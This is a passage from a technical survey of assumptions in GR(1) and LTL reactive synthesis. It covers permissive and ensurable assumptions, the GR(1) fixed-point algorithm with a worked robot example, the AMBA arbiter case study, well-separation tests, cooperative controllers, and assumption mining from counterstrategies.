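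A specification can have infinitely many optimal assumptions, so Brenguier lets the designer guide the choice. The designer can supply scenarios, which are behaviours the controller must allow, or start from an assumption that is too strong and generalise it. For example, the designer of a network protocol might assume that the network never loses two packets in a row. A controller built on this assumption alone is not guaranteed to work after a second consecutive loss. The generalised assumption is only that a packet the sender keeps sending is eventually acknowledged, and the corresponding controller is the classical alternating bit protocol.

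Ensurable assumptions suit an environment that can react to the system's outputs. If the inputs come from a file written in advance, an assumption such as $F\,\text{out} \leftrightarrow F\,\text{in}$ makes no sense, because the file cannot react. For this case, Brenguier proposes input-only assumptions, which depend only on the input sequence. Every non-empty input-only assumption is ensurable, since the environment can follow an allowed sequence whatever the system does. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) adopts a similar restriction for its recurring assumptions and describes it as common but not necessary.

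Restricting assumptions to inputs can force them to be strong when the system cannot foresee future inputs. Suppose a robot has a single try at a door and needs it to be unlocked one step later. For each $n$, "the door is unlocked at step $n$" is an optimal input-only assumption, and no two of these are comparable. Input-only assumptions are even more restrictive for $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$. They can allow at most two input sequences, because for any fixed controller, the first input determines all the later inputs that would make its outputs correct.

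### Permissive assumptions

An assumption may also serve as a requirement on another component that engineers have yet to build. In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) argue that it should then allow every successful play. They call an assumption permissive if every play that satisfies $S$ also satisfies $A$. Of the arbiter's five sufficient candidates, only $\psi_5$ and $\psi_6$ are permissive. The other three exclude the successful play in which the client makes one request, receives its grant at the next step and cancels from then on.

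A non-permissive assumption may rule out the only solution acceptable to the other component. In one example, component 0 needs the play to stay within the states $v_1$ and $v_2$ from some point on, while component 1 needs it to stay in $v_1$. The earlier fair-edge algorithm finds a fairness assumption that requires component 1 to keep leaving $v_1$ whenever the play keeps visiting it. This assumption is enough for component 0 but makes component 1's goal impossible. Requiring component 1 to take one harmful edge only finitely often is also enough for component 0, and it leaves both goals achievable.

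Anand and colleagues build their assumptions from a few templates:

- A safety template forbids an edge completely.
- A co-liveness template allows an edge only finitely often. Fair edges cannot express this, because they can require a move but never require the environment to stop making it.
- A live group is a set of edges. If the play visits their starting states infinitely often, it must take at least one edge of the group infinitely often. Where either of two edges would lead to the target, making both fair demands too much, while a live group requires only one of them.

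For parity objectives, a live group can also be conditional, applying only if the play visits certain states infinitely often. The resulting assumption is permissive, the environment can satisfy it from every state, and the system wins under it from the whole cooperative region. Computing it takes $O(n^4)$ time for a game with $n$ states. This avoids the NP-hardness of finding the smallest fair set, but the assumption may not be minimal.

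Brenguier's optimal ensurable assumptions are also permissive. If such an assumption excluded a successful play, a controller that aimed for that play would dominate the controller behind the assumption. But these assumptions stop constraining the environment as soon as the system departs from that controller, which makes them awkward to hand to another team before the system's design is settled. The templates restrict the environment's moves without fixing a controller.

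The tool SImPA implements the templates. Anand and colleagues compared it with their re-implementation of GIST, an earlier tool that uses forbidden and fair edges, on 230 parity games from the reactive synthesis competition's benchmarks. SImPA produced an assumption for every game, took 65 seconds on average, and was always faster than GIST. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and failed to find a sufficient assumption on 20.

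They also ran both tools on an arbiter with two clients. The usual hand-written assumption requires a client with the bus to release it eventually, and forbids a waiting client from withdrawing its request. In 0.01 seconds, SImPA computed a more permissive assumption consisting only of live groups. This assumption requires certain releases to happen eventually if the play keeps returning to the states where they are needed, but does not fix every move in between. GIST took 6.44 seconds and returned fair edges that some successful plays do not use infinitely often. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) later used permissive templates in an algorithm that negotiates a contract between two components, each with its own objective.

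## GR(1) specifications and how they are solved

Synthesis takes much less computation when the assumptions and guarantees have a restricted form. The best-known restriction is Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. It avoids translating an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton, the step that makes general synthesis doubly exponential.

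### The form of a specification

A GR(1) specification has three parts for each player.

| Part | Environment | System |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | $\theta_e$ limits the first inputs | $\theta_s$ limits the first outputs |
| Safety rules | $\rho_e$ limits the next inputs, given the current inputs and outputs | $\rho_s$ limits the next outputs, given the current values and the next inputs |
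| Recurring conditions | $p_1, \dots, p_m$ | $q_1, \dots, q_n$ |

The recurring conditions are Boolean formulas about a single step, and together they form the winning condition:

$$(GF p_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF p_m) \to (GF q_1 \wedge \dots \wedge GF q_n)$$

If every $p_i$ holds infinitely often, then every $q_j$ must hold infinitely often. At each step the environment picks its inputs first and the system responds, so the controller is a Mealy machine. A player with no legal move loses.

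The name GR(1) comes from reactivity properties, also called Streett conditions, which are conjunctions of implications $GF p \to GF q$. GR(1) allows only one such implication, hence the 1, but generalizes it by allowing several conditions on each side.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the form with a lift. The input $b_j$ means there is a request on floor $j$, and the output $f_j$ means the lift is there. The environment's safety rules keep each request active until the lift arrives and then clear it. The system's safety rules let the lift move at most one floor per step, and upwards only if there is a request. The recurring guarantees include $b_j \to f_j$ for every floor $j$. Because passengers cannot withdraw a request, $GF(b_j \to f_j)$ means that the lift answers every request on floor $j$.

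### What GR(1) can and cannot express

The response property $G(r \to F g)$ does not have the required form, but an engineer can add a variable $w$ that is true while a request is waiting. Safety rules update $w$ at each step, and the recurring guarantee is $GF \neg w$. The same method works for every property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize. These properties include most of the patterns in a standard catalogue of LTL specifications. This method enlarges the state space, because each state of the game must include the current states of all these automata.

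Two useful kinds of property remain out of reach:

- **Persistence alongside recurrence.** A robot may have to stay in a stable zone from some point on, $FG s$, while also sending a signal infinitely often. $FG s$ by itself does fit, as $GF \neg s \to GF\,\text{false}$, but this leaves no room for a recurring guarantee.
- **Strong fairness.** The assumption $GF a \to GF b$ could mean that if the robot keeps coming to a door, the operator keeps opening it. GR(1) can only express the unconditional assumption $GF b$.

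### Deriving the fixed point

The algorithm's one basic operation maps a set of states $S$ to $\mathrm{Pre}(S)$, the set of states from which the system can force the next state to be in $S$.

The delivery robot's reachability game was solved by applying this operation repeatedly, starting with the target and adding states until nothing changed. The result is a least fixed point, written $\mu$. Least fixed points describe goals that the system must reach in finitely many steps. A greatest fixed point, written $\nu$, is computed by starting with all states and removing those that fail a condition until nothing changes. It describes behaviour that the system can keep up forever.

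Suppose the system is currently pursuing the guarantee $q_j$. It can make an acceptable move in three situations:

- **Arrive:** $q_j$ holds now, and the system can move to a state in $Z$, the set from which it can continue with the next guarantee.
- **Approach:** the system can move to a state in $Y$, the set of states already found to be closer to $q_j$.
- **Wait:** some $p_i$ is false now, and the system can stay in $X$, a set in which one of these three moves is always available.

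Combining them gives the winning region:

$$\nu Z.\ \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n}\ \mu Y.\ \bigvee_{i=1}^{m}\ \nu X.\ \big(q_j \wedge \mathrm{Pre}(Z)\big) \vee \mathrm{Pre}(Y) \vee \big(\neg p_i \wedge \mathrm{Pre}(X)\big)$$

$X$ is a greatest fixed point because the system may wait forever, but only if $p_i$ is false from some point on, which violates an assumption. Whenever $p_i$ holds, the system must reach $q_j$ or get closer to it. $Y$ is a least fixed point, so the system can get closer only finitely many times before it reaches $q_j$. The system therefore reaches $q_j$ if every $p_i$ holds infinitely often. $Z$ is a greatest fixed point because the system must keep moving on to the next guarantee forever.

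Under the formula, the system wins by waiting forever even if it keeps $p_i$ false itself. Excluding such wins requires a fourth nested fixed point.

### A worked example

A robot must collect parcels infinitely often and deliver parcels infinitely often. An operator controls the door to the bay.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot | system | door, annex | collect |
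| door | environment | door (stays shut), bay (opens) | $p$ is false |
| bay | system | depot | deliver |
| annex | system | yard | collect |
| yard | system | yard | deliver |

The only assumption is $GF p$, where $p$ is false at the door and true everywhere else. It rules out an operator who leaves the robot waiting at the door forever.

In the first pass, $Z$ contains all five states. For the guarantee "collect", the depot and the annex enter $Y$ immediately. The door does not, because the operator may open it and send the robot to the bay, which is still outside the set. In the next round the bay enters because it leads to the depot. The door now enters as a place to wait, since both moves from it stay inside the set. The yard never enters, because a robot there can never collect again.

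For "deliver", the bay and the yard enter immediately, together with the door as a waiting place. The depot and the annex follow in the next round. All five states can therefore reach a delivery point, but only four can reach a collection point, so the yard drops out of $Z$.

The second pass removes the annex. It is a collection point, but the robot's only move from there leads to the yard, which is no longer in $Z$. The depot stays because the robot can go to the door instead. The third pass changes nothing, so the winning region is the depot, the door and the bay. Without the assumption, the robot would lose from every state.

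The intermediate sets also give the controller. A counter tracks the current guarantee and advances to the next, in a fixed rotation, when the system reaches a state that satisfies the current one. Until then, the system moves to a state that entered $Y$ in an earlier round, or waits if it cannot. In this example, the robot goes from the depot to the door, waits for it to open, delivers at the bay and returns. The controller needs at most $n$ memory values.

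### The cost

Let $N$ be the number of states, and let a symbolic step be one computation of $\mathrm{Pre}$ on a whole set. Each of the three nested loops can run up to $N$ times, and the innermost one runs for every pair of an assumption and a guarantee, so a direct implementation needs $O(mnN^3)$ symbolic steps. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) explains that the sets only shrink from one outer pass to the next, so the search for $X$ can resume from its earlier result. This reduces the bound to $O(mnN^2)$. An algorithm that handles states one at a time takes $O(mnNT)$ time, where $T$ is the number of transitions.

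With $k$ Boolean variables there are $2^k$ states, so GR(1) synthesis takes time exponential in the number of variables, while full LTL synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Tools usually store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that represent Boolean functions. A single symbolic step can then process many states without listing them, although the step may be slow if the diagram is large.

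### Strict and plain implication

The natural way to read a GR(1) specification is as a plain implication from all the assumptions to all the guarantees:

$$\Big(\theta_e \wedge G\rho_e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF p_i\Big) \to \Big(\theta_s \wedge G\rho_s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF q_j\Big)$$

This allows the system to break its own safety rules if the environment later fails to meet a recurring assumption. The game described above is less permissive, because the system can make only legal moves for as long as the environment does. It corresponds to the strict implication

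$$(\theta_e \to \theta_s) \wedge \big(\theta_e \to G(H\rho_e \to \rho_s)\big) \wedge \Big((\theta_e \wedge G\rho_e) \to \big(\bigwedge_i GF p_i \to \bigwedge_j GF q_j\big)\Big)$$

where $H\rho_e$ means that $\rho_e$ has held at every step so far.

Every controller for the strict implication also satisfies the plain one, but not the reverse. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep its input $x$ true and make $x$ equal to the output $y$ infinitely often. The system must keep $y$ equal to $x$ and make $y$ false infinitely often. Under the plain implication, the system wins by always choosing the opposite of $x$. This breaks its safety rule at once but prevents the environment from ever making the two values equal. Under the strict implication, $y$ must stay true as long as $x$ does, so $y$ cannot be false infinitely often and the specification is unrealizable.

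A second example, credited to Oded Maler, requires each player to keep increasing a number that has an upper limit, so both players must eventually fail. If the environment's limit is 10 and the system's is 5, the system fails first, and the specification is realizable under the plain implication but not under the strict one. If the limits are swapped, the environment fails first, and the specification is realizable under both.

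Bloem and colleagues prefer the strict version because it alerts the engineer when the system can succeed only by breaking its own safety rules. The same algorithm can solve the plain version if the game allows both players to make any move. Two extra variables then record whether each player has broken its initial condition or safety rules, and the winning condition refers to these variables.

The timing of a safety check can also let the system win in a way the engineer did not intend. Suppose the environment counts loaded packages from 0 to 3 and must add one whenever the system loads another. An engineer adds the guarantee "do not load when the count is 3". Many GR(1) tools apply such a rule only to moves out of a state, so the system can still enter a state in which the count is 3 and it is loading. The environment moves next and loses because it has no legal input. Spectra, a GR(1)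 language and toolset, introduced a separate keyword to avoid this confusion.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

The first large test of GR(1) synthesis on an industrial design used the arbiter for ARM's Advanced High-performance Bus, which is part of the AMBA standard for connecting components on a chip. The bus connects up to 16 masters, which start transfers, with up to 16 slaves, which respond. The arbiter decides which master uses the bus next and must not interrupt a locked transfer.

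The specification by Bloem and colleagues has four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. One assumption is that the slaves are ready infinitely often, since a slave that is never ready would block the bus. Another is that a master with a locked transfer of unspecified length eventually lowers its request. One guarantee makes the bus fair by requiring that each master, infinitely often, either has the bus or is not requesting it. The ARM standard does not require fairness, but without this guarantee the arbiter could ignore every master.

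Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Checking realizability took only a small fraction of this time. Most of the time went into building the strategy, particularly reordering the BDDs to keep them small.

The synthesized circuit for one master was about as large as a handwritten one. The handwritten design hardly grew as masters were added, but with 10 masters the synthesized circuit was about a hundred times larger. It was also too complicated to modify by hand, although the specification was short and easy to change.

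Writing the specification took considerable work because the ARM standard left many points open and the team had to introduce extra signals to express the requirements. The formulation also greatly affected performance. For example, adding a single variable for the current master's request allowed the tool to handle considerably larger instances. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger later found an even more efficient formulation.

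The specification still had to be validated, even though the synthesized circuit was correct by construction. ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the specification, which Bloem and colleagues take as anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can read such specifications. In their experience, a mistake is immediately apparent because the specification is unrealizable or the circuit behaves nonsensically, but its cause is hard to find. They also note that the circuit may behave arbitrarily once the environment violates an assumption.

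### Tools for larger specifications

Later tools made the method easier to use. Slugs is a GR(1) synthesizer designed to be extended. Spectra adds arrays, counters, reusable patterns and operators that refer to the past, which it translates into GR(1). It can also find unrealizable cores and suggest additional assumptions. Spectra is slower than slugs on small specifications but faster on large ones.

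Undergraduates at Tel Aviv University used Spectra in project classes between 2015 and 2020, producing 327 versions of specifications for Lego robots and other systems. Synthesis on the students' laptops took from less than five seconds to about a minute. Writing the specifications was harder. Students often wrote step-by-step instructions, such as "if there is no cargo, drive forward", and then had to add exceptions for obstacles and emergency stops. This style often made specifications unrealizable.

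Controllers written out state by state soon became too large for the Java compiler, so the students ran controllers with up to $2^{70}$ states directly from BDDs. Spectra can also compute each move when the controller needs it instead of building the strategy first, which was the slowest part of the AMBA study.

### Beyond GR(1)

A single requirement outside GR(1) used to force an engineer to switch to a much slower LTL tool. Reboot, a prototype from 2024, avoids this by keeping the safety rules as a symbolic game graph and accepting any LTL formula as the winning condition. It represents the winning condition as a chain of sets of plays, each contained in the one before. A play satisfies the condition if it belongs to none of the sets, or if the last set containing it is at an even position in the chain.

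Two sets are enough for a GR(1) condition. Set 1 contains the plays on which some guarantee fails to recur, and set 2 contains the plays in set 1 on which some assumption also fails to recur. A play satisfies the condition if it is outside set 1, because all the guarantees recur, or if it is in set 2, because an assumption does not. The fixed point that reboot derives from this chain simplifies to essentially the GR(1) formula.

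On GR(1) problems, reboot evaluates the fixed point about as fast as slugs, but translating the winning condition can take much longer. For a lift with 20 floors, the translation took 650 of the 670 seconds. The LTL synthesizer Strix was slower on the same benchmarks because it tries to list the states explicitly. A version of the AMBA arbiter with 15 masters has 77 Boolean variables, so it has up to $2^{77}$ states.

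*Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, extends GR(1) to integers and real numbers, where the number of states can be infinite. It keeps the three nested loops but replaces BDDs with arithmetic formulas, which a constraint solver manipulates. The problem is undecidable, so the loops may never finish.

In one of their examples, a robot must keep its position between 0 and 6 and visit both ends infinitely often. At each step it can move by one unit or stay where it is, and wind adds a disturbance between $-1$ and 1. The assumption is that the wind blows in each direction infinitely often, since a constant headwind could hold the robot in place. The method first produced a controller more than 33,000 characters long, then simplified it to about 400. For a lift with 10 floors, it determined the winning region about six times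 as fast as the tool rpgsolve and ten times as fast as gensys-ltl.

Maderbacher and Bloem go further and look for one controller that works for every length of track. Their tool, Prasanva, synthesizes controllers for a few specific lengths and generalizes them into one program. It then tries to prove that the program works for all lengths. If the proof fails, the tool adds the length that caused the failure to its examples and tries again. Synthesizing one controller for all lengths is undecidable even if synthesis for each length is decidable.

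Prasanva solved 29 of 31 benchmarks within five minutes each. Of the two comparison tools, sweap solved two benchmarks and Issy synthesized no controller. In one benchmark that Prasanva solved, no controller can meet every guarantee, and the system wins by making the assumption false and keeping it false.

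## Guarantees met by breaking the assumptions

A controller for $A \to G$ has to meet the guarantees $G$ only on plays where the assumptions $A$ hold. This is reasonable when the environment breaks its assumptions by itself. But the system's outputs often affect whether the environment can meet $A$, so the system can also win by preventing it from doing so, even if $G$ fails.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare such a system to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning the match or by injuring one of the team's own players in the last few minutes.

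### The withheld grant

Their formal example has a client that requests service by raising $r$ and a system that grants it by raising $g$:

$$\big(GF r \wedge G(r \to X(\neg r\,W\,g))\big) \to G(r \to X g)$$

The assumptions are that the client makes infinitely many requests and never repeats a request before it gets a grant. The guarantee is that a grant follows each request at the next step. A controller that grants at every step satisfies the formula, but so does one that never grants. Without a grant, the client must either repeat its first request too early or stop requesting forever, and both break an assumption.

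Strict implication, the usual semantics of GR(1), excludes this controller because the missing grant breaks the safety rule $G(r \to X g)$ before the client violates any assumption. But weakening the guarantee to $G(r \to F g)$ brings the problem back. No finite run violates this liveness property, so the system can withhold every grant without breaking a safety rule, and the client is still stuck.

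*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) gives an example in which a door is assumed to be open infinitely often, but never to open while the robot stands just inside it. A robot that stops there forever makes it impossible to satisfy both assumptions, so it no longer has to carry out its mission. An engineer could fix this by rewriting the first assumption to let the door stay shut while the robot stands there. But a specification can contain many such loopholes, and they are hard to find by hand.

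### Four goals for a controller

Bloem and colleagues regard correctness as only one of four goals:

- **Be correct:** meet the guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy:** meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up:** try to meet the guarantees even if the environment could prevent it, because it may not do its worst.
- **Cooperate:** allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

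They compare approaches by the value each one gives to the four possible outcomes. Only the order within a column matters.

| Outcome | Plain implication | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication, forcing the environment to violate its assumptions is as good as meeting the guarantees. Error-resilient synthesis prefers to meet the guarantees, but still ranks forcing a violation above failing the guarantees while the assumptions hold. Cooperative synthesis reverses the order of those last two outcomes. This suits designs made of several components, where the environment of one component is the rest of the same product, because a component that forces its neighbours to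 break their specifications causes a fault in the whole. None of the approaches that Bloem and colleagues surveyed achieved all four goals.

### Testing for well-separation

A specification is well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) presents a test for this property. The test keeps the assumptions, removes the system's initial conditions and safety rules, and replaces its recurring guarantees with $GF\,\text{false}$. No play can satisfy this guarantee, so the system can win only by making an assumption fail. If the system can win from at least one state that the environment can reach under its own rules, the original specification is not well-separated.

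An ordinary GR(1) solver can run the test. In the formula for the winning region, the move that reaches a guarantee disappears, which leaves

$$\mu Y.\ \bigvee_{i=1}^{m}\ \nu X.\ \mathrm{Pre}(Y) \vee \big(\neg p_i \wedge \mathrm{Pre}(X)\big)$$

For the client above, the recurring assumption is $p = r$, and three states are enough if the system never grants:

| State | Request now? | Possible next states |
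|---|---|---|
| idle | no | idle, asking |
| asking | yes | waiting |
| waiting | no | waiting |

The first round adds "waiting" to $Y$, because $p$ is false there and the play never leaves. The second round adds "asking", which leads to "waiting". It also adds "idle", because the client can only stay idle, with $p$ false, or move to "asking". The system therefore wins from every state, and the specification fails the test. One repair is to assume that the client is asking or waiting infinitely often. The client can always satisfy this by making a request and then waiting, so the system can no longer falsify the assumption by withholding grants.

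The test is closely related to environment-realizability, the condition that Chatterjee and colleagues placed on assumptions. Because the game is determined, the system can force a violation of the assumptions from the initial state exactly when no environment strategy guarantees them. Well-separation extends this condition to later states.

Maoz and Ringert evaluated their tool on 79 specifications and found that the defect is common. The tool also computes a strategy that forces the violation, and a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it, called a core. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) studies a different defect, which is also common. An element is inherently vacuous if removing it would not change the specification's meaning. Removing such elements can speed up synthesis considerably, but their presence does not by itself let the system escape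 its guarantees.

### Non-conflicting strategies

Well-separation is hard to satisfy when the two players share a space, because each can usually block the other. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates this with a maze of two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. One robot starts in the lower right corner and must visit that corner and the upper left corner infinitely often. A second robot, which acts as a moving obstacle, starts in the lower left corner. The assumption is that the obstacle visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often, so it cannot block the middle column forever.

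The robot could sensibly wait until the obstacle has moved up to the upper right corner, then pass through the middle to the upper left and return the same way. The GR(1) tool slugs produced a different strategy. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle does not set off at once, the robot may stop in the middle column and block it permanently. In both cases the obstacle cannot complete its rounds, so the robot wins without completing its own.

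Majumdar and colleagues therefore require the strategy to be non-conflicting. At every point in a play, the environment must still have a way to continue that satisfies its recurring assumptions. Let $L(f)$ be the set of plays that follow the system strategy $f$, let $L(A)$ be the set that satisfy the assumptions, and let $\mathrm{pfx}$ give the finite beginnings of a set of plays. The requirement is

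$$\mathrm{pfx}(L(f)) = \mathrm{pfx}(L(f) \cap L(A))$$

Whether a strategy is non-conflicting cannot be checked on each play separately, so being non-conflicting is not a trace property. Suppose a strategy lets the obstacle either circle through three cells forever or leave the circle at any time and go to its target. The strategy is non-conflicting, even though the obstacle circles forever in one of its plays. If that were its only play, the strategy would be conflicting. An LTL formula describes a set of individual plays, so no extra LTL guarantee can require a strategy to be non-conflicting, but a branching-time formula can. For a single assumption $GF p$, the formula is $AG\,EF\,p$, which means that from every reachable point some continuation reaches $p$.

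The synthesis algorithm itself therefore has to change, because the standard GR(1) formula treats waiting for a door to open the same as holding it shut. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth nested fixed point to the formula's three so that the environment can always still satisfy its assumptions. Evaluating a formula with $d$ alternating fixed points takes $O(n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil})$ time, so the bound is $O(n^2)$ with either three or four. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the system lets it, the resulting controller ensures that both the assumptions and the guarantees hold.

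### Cooperative and kind controllers

Ehlers and colleagues had earlier developed a similar method for robots. Their cooperative controllers always leave open some continuation in which the environment meets all its assumptions, including the safety rules. The method changes the GR(1) algorithm in three ways:

1. It forbids system moves that leave the environment without a legal input.
2. It accepts a waiting place only if the players could together make progress from there towards the current guarantee.
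3. It requires a path from every winning state to each of the environment's recurring conditions, without leaving the winning region.

The third change matters when the robot's mission does not depend on a particular assumption, because without it the robot could still block that assumption. The finished controller alternates between working towards its own goals and the environment's. If the environment could reach one of its goals but does not, the controller moves on to the next.

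Ehlers and colleagues tested the method on a maze of 32 by 32 cells with a moving obstacle and a door, a game with $2^{21}$ positions. Standard synthesis took about 28 seconds and 205 megabytes of memory. Cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds, about 17 times as long, and 590 megabytes, although the two problems are in the same complexity class. A cooperative controller may not exist, for example if the environment can always manoeuvre itself into a position with no legal move. The system can then use an ordinary winning strategy and switch to a cooperative one if play reaches a state from which one exists.

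*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also constrains the controller instead of rewriting the specification. Its kind controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption, even where the specification would allow them to. The paper also provides heuristics that quickly detect non-well-separated specifications.

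A non-conflicting or cooperative controller leaves the environment a way to meet its assumptions, but this may require particular moves at particular times, which the environment may not manage without knowing the controller's strategy. In a well-separated specification, by contrast, the environment has a strategy for meeting its assumptions whatever the system does.

### Robots that abandon their tasks

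*Realizability Is Not Enough* investigates the problem in controllers for two versions of a coffee machine, two versions of a simulated delivery robot, a river-crossing puzzle and a quadcopter. David Conner's team built software that generates a GR(1) specification from a list of the robot's capabilities, such as moving and grabbing, and turns the resulting strategy into an executable controller. When the controller activates a capability, the environment reports either completion or failure. For each of the six cases, the team planned up to eight specifications, combining two ways of encoding capabilities, two ways of handling failures, and the presence or absence of a memory of unfinished attempts.

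An environment that reports failure every time can prevent almost any task from being completed. A natural assumption is that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Let $a$ mean that the controller activates a capability, and $c$ that the capability reports completion. The team first wrote the assumption as $GF(a \to X c)$. This is too weak, because the implication holds at every step where the robot does something else, such as recording a failure in a log. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail without breaking the assumption. Under this assumption, the specifications for the river puzzle and the delivery robot were unrealizable.

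The obvious repair is to add a variable $w$ that becomes true with the first attempt and stays true until the capability reports completion. The assumption becomes $GF(w \to X c)$. This made the specifications realizable, but it also let the controller falsify the assumption. If an attempt fails and the controller never tries again, the capability never reports completion, because only an activated capability reports an outcome. Then $w$ stays true forever, the assumption is false, and the controller no longer has to finish the task.

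The synthesized strategies used this loophole. In one, the delivery robot can enter a three-state loop in which it repeatedly tries to put down an item and never moves again. The team wrote an auditor to find such traps by searching a finished strategy for cycles from which the goal is unreachable. For the delivery robot without doors, it found traps in all 44 strategies synthesized under this assumption, which covered two encodings and 22 variable orders. It also found them in the one version with doors for which synthesis finished under this assumption, and in both quadcopter versions. The 44 strategies are good evidence that the trap does not depend on encoding or variable order, but they are all for the same task, so they can't be used to estimate how common such traps are.

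All the traps came from specifications that were not well-separated. But some specifications for the coffee machine and the river puzzle had the same defect and still produced strategies without traps.

The well-separation test can also flag a harmless assumption. It flagged every full specification of the delivery robot without doors, partly because of the assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The test ignores the system's guarantees, including the rule against grabbing a second item, so it included states that no correct controller would reach. The team rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one and compared the two forms on seven specifications. The strategies were identical in every pair. Five of the specifications became well-separated, but the two that used $w$ in the assumption did not, and they still produced traps.

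Adding a guarantee that the robot keeps retrying unfinished attempts, $GF(\neg w \vee a)$, did not help either. The trap remained because a broken assumption cancels all the recurring guarantees, including the new one. Conner's team recommends removing the assumption and weakening the guarantee, so that the robot must infinitely often either reach its goal or observe a failure. This formulation, without the extra memory, was the only one that produced working controllers for all six cases under both encodings within the time limit. However, a robot whose attempts keep failing satisfies the specification without ever finishing, so the robot is guaranteed to reach its goal only if the number of failures is finite.

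### Falsification against an enemy

Bloem and colleagues acknowledge that withholding every grant may be intended if the environment is purely adversarial. In some games, a player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move. This comparison works if the environment loses something the designer cares about when it breaks an assumption. But most assumptions in synthesis describe how the environment is expected to behave, for example that a client will keep making requests, and the environment is not penalized for breaking them. If the environment's only goal is to make the guarantee fail, a controller that never grants lets it achieve that goal.

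Stopping the environment is sometimes a success. A security robot that traps an intruder has done its job, even if the specification assumes that the intruder keeps moving. The designer can specify this by making a trapped intruder an acceptable outcome in the guarantee and an exception in the assumption. This lets the robot trap the intruder without generally allowing it to win by breaking assumptions.

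The problem is harder when the guarantees conflict with the assumptions. If the robot in the maze had to guard the lower left corner permanently, it would have to keep the obstacle out, and no non-conflicting strategy would exist. D'Ippolito and colleagues (2013) proposed a weaker requirement that would allow this. A system may force an assumption to fail only if every other system that achieves the guarantees would also have to.

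## Mining assumptions from counterstrategies

A counterstrategy is a strategy for the environment that prevents every controller from satisfying the specification. Assumption mining uses the counterstrategy to derive a short formula that rules it out, which an engineer can read and add to the specification. The game-graph method of Chatterjee and colleagues is more general, but it may produce an automaton that is hard to read.

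### The refinement loop

Mining repeats the following steps:

1. Check whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. Otherwise compute a counterstrategy.
3. Find a formula that holds on at least one play of the counterstrategy.
4. Add the negation of this formula as an assumption, unless it contradicts the existing assumptions.
5. Return to step 1.

A new assumption defeats a counterstrategy if it excludes even one of its plays, because a counterstrategy has to satisfy the assumptions on all its plays. Several formulas may exclude the same counterstrategy, so the possible additions form a tree, which tools usually search breadth first.

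Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, run the loop on the three-floor lift, which may move up only while there is a request but must visit every floor infinitely often. The inputs $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the requests, and $p$ stands for $b_1 \vee b_2 \vee b_3$, "there is a request". The existing assumptions are that there are no requests at the start and that each request lasts until the lift arrives. The environment wins by never making a request, and its counterstrategy yields three candidates:

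| True of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $F \neg p$ | $G p$ | contradicts the assumption about the start |
| $F(\neg p \wedge X \neg p)$ | $G(\neg p \to X p)$ | realizable |
| $FG \neg p$ | $GF p$ | realizable |

The loop therefore ends after one round. Under $GF p$, the lift can climb one floor whenever there is a request and come down at any time. Alur and colleagues prefer this assumption to $G(\neg p \to X p)$, which requires a request right after every step without one.

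Other specifications need several rounds. One is a variant of the arbiter with cancellations, with inputs $r$ (request) and $c$ (clear) and outputs $g$ (grant) and $v$ (valid). Besides the earlier rules, $v$ must be low whenever $c$ is high, and $g \wedge v$ must hold infinitely often. The first counterstrategy keeps both inputs high forever. The candidate $GF \neg r$ excludes this counterstrategy but does not address its cause, so the next one varies $r$ and still keeps $c$ high. Two of the refinements that finally succeed imply $G \neg c$, which forbids the client from ever clearing. The weaker assumption that $c$ is low for two steps in a row infinitely often would be enough, because the arbiter can make a valid grant in the second step unless it has just made one. GR(1) cannot express this assumption without an extra variable, since its recurring conditions refer to single steps.

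### Templates, graph patterns and interpolants

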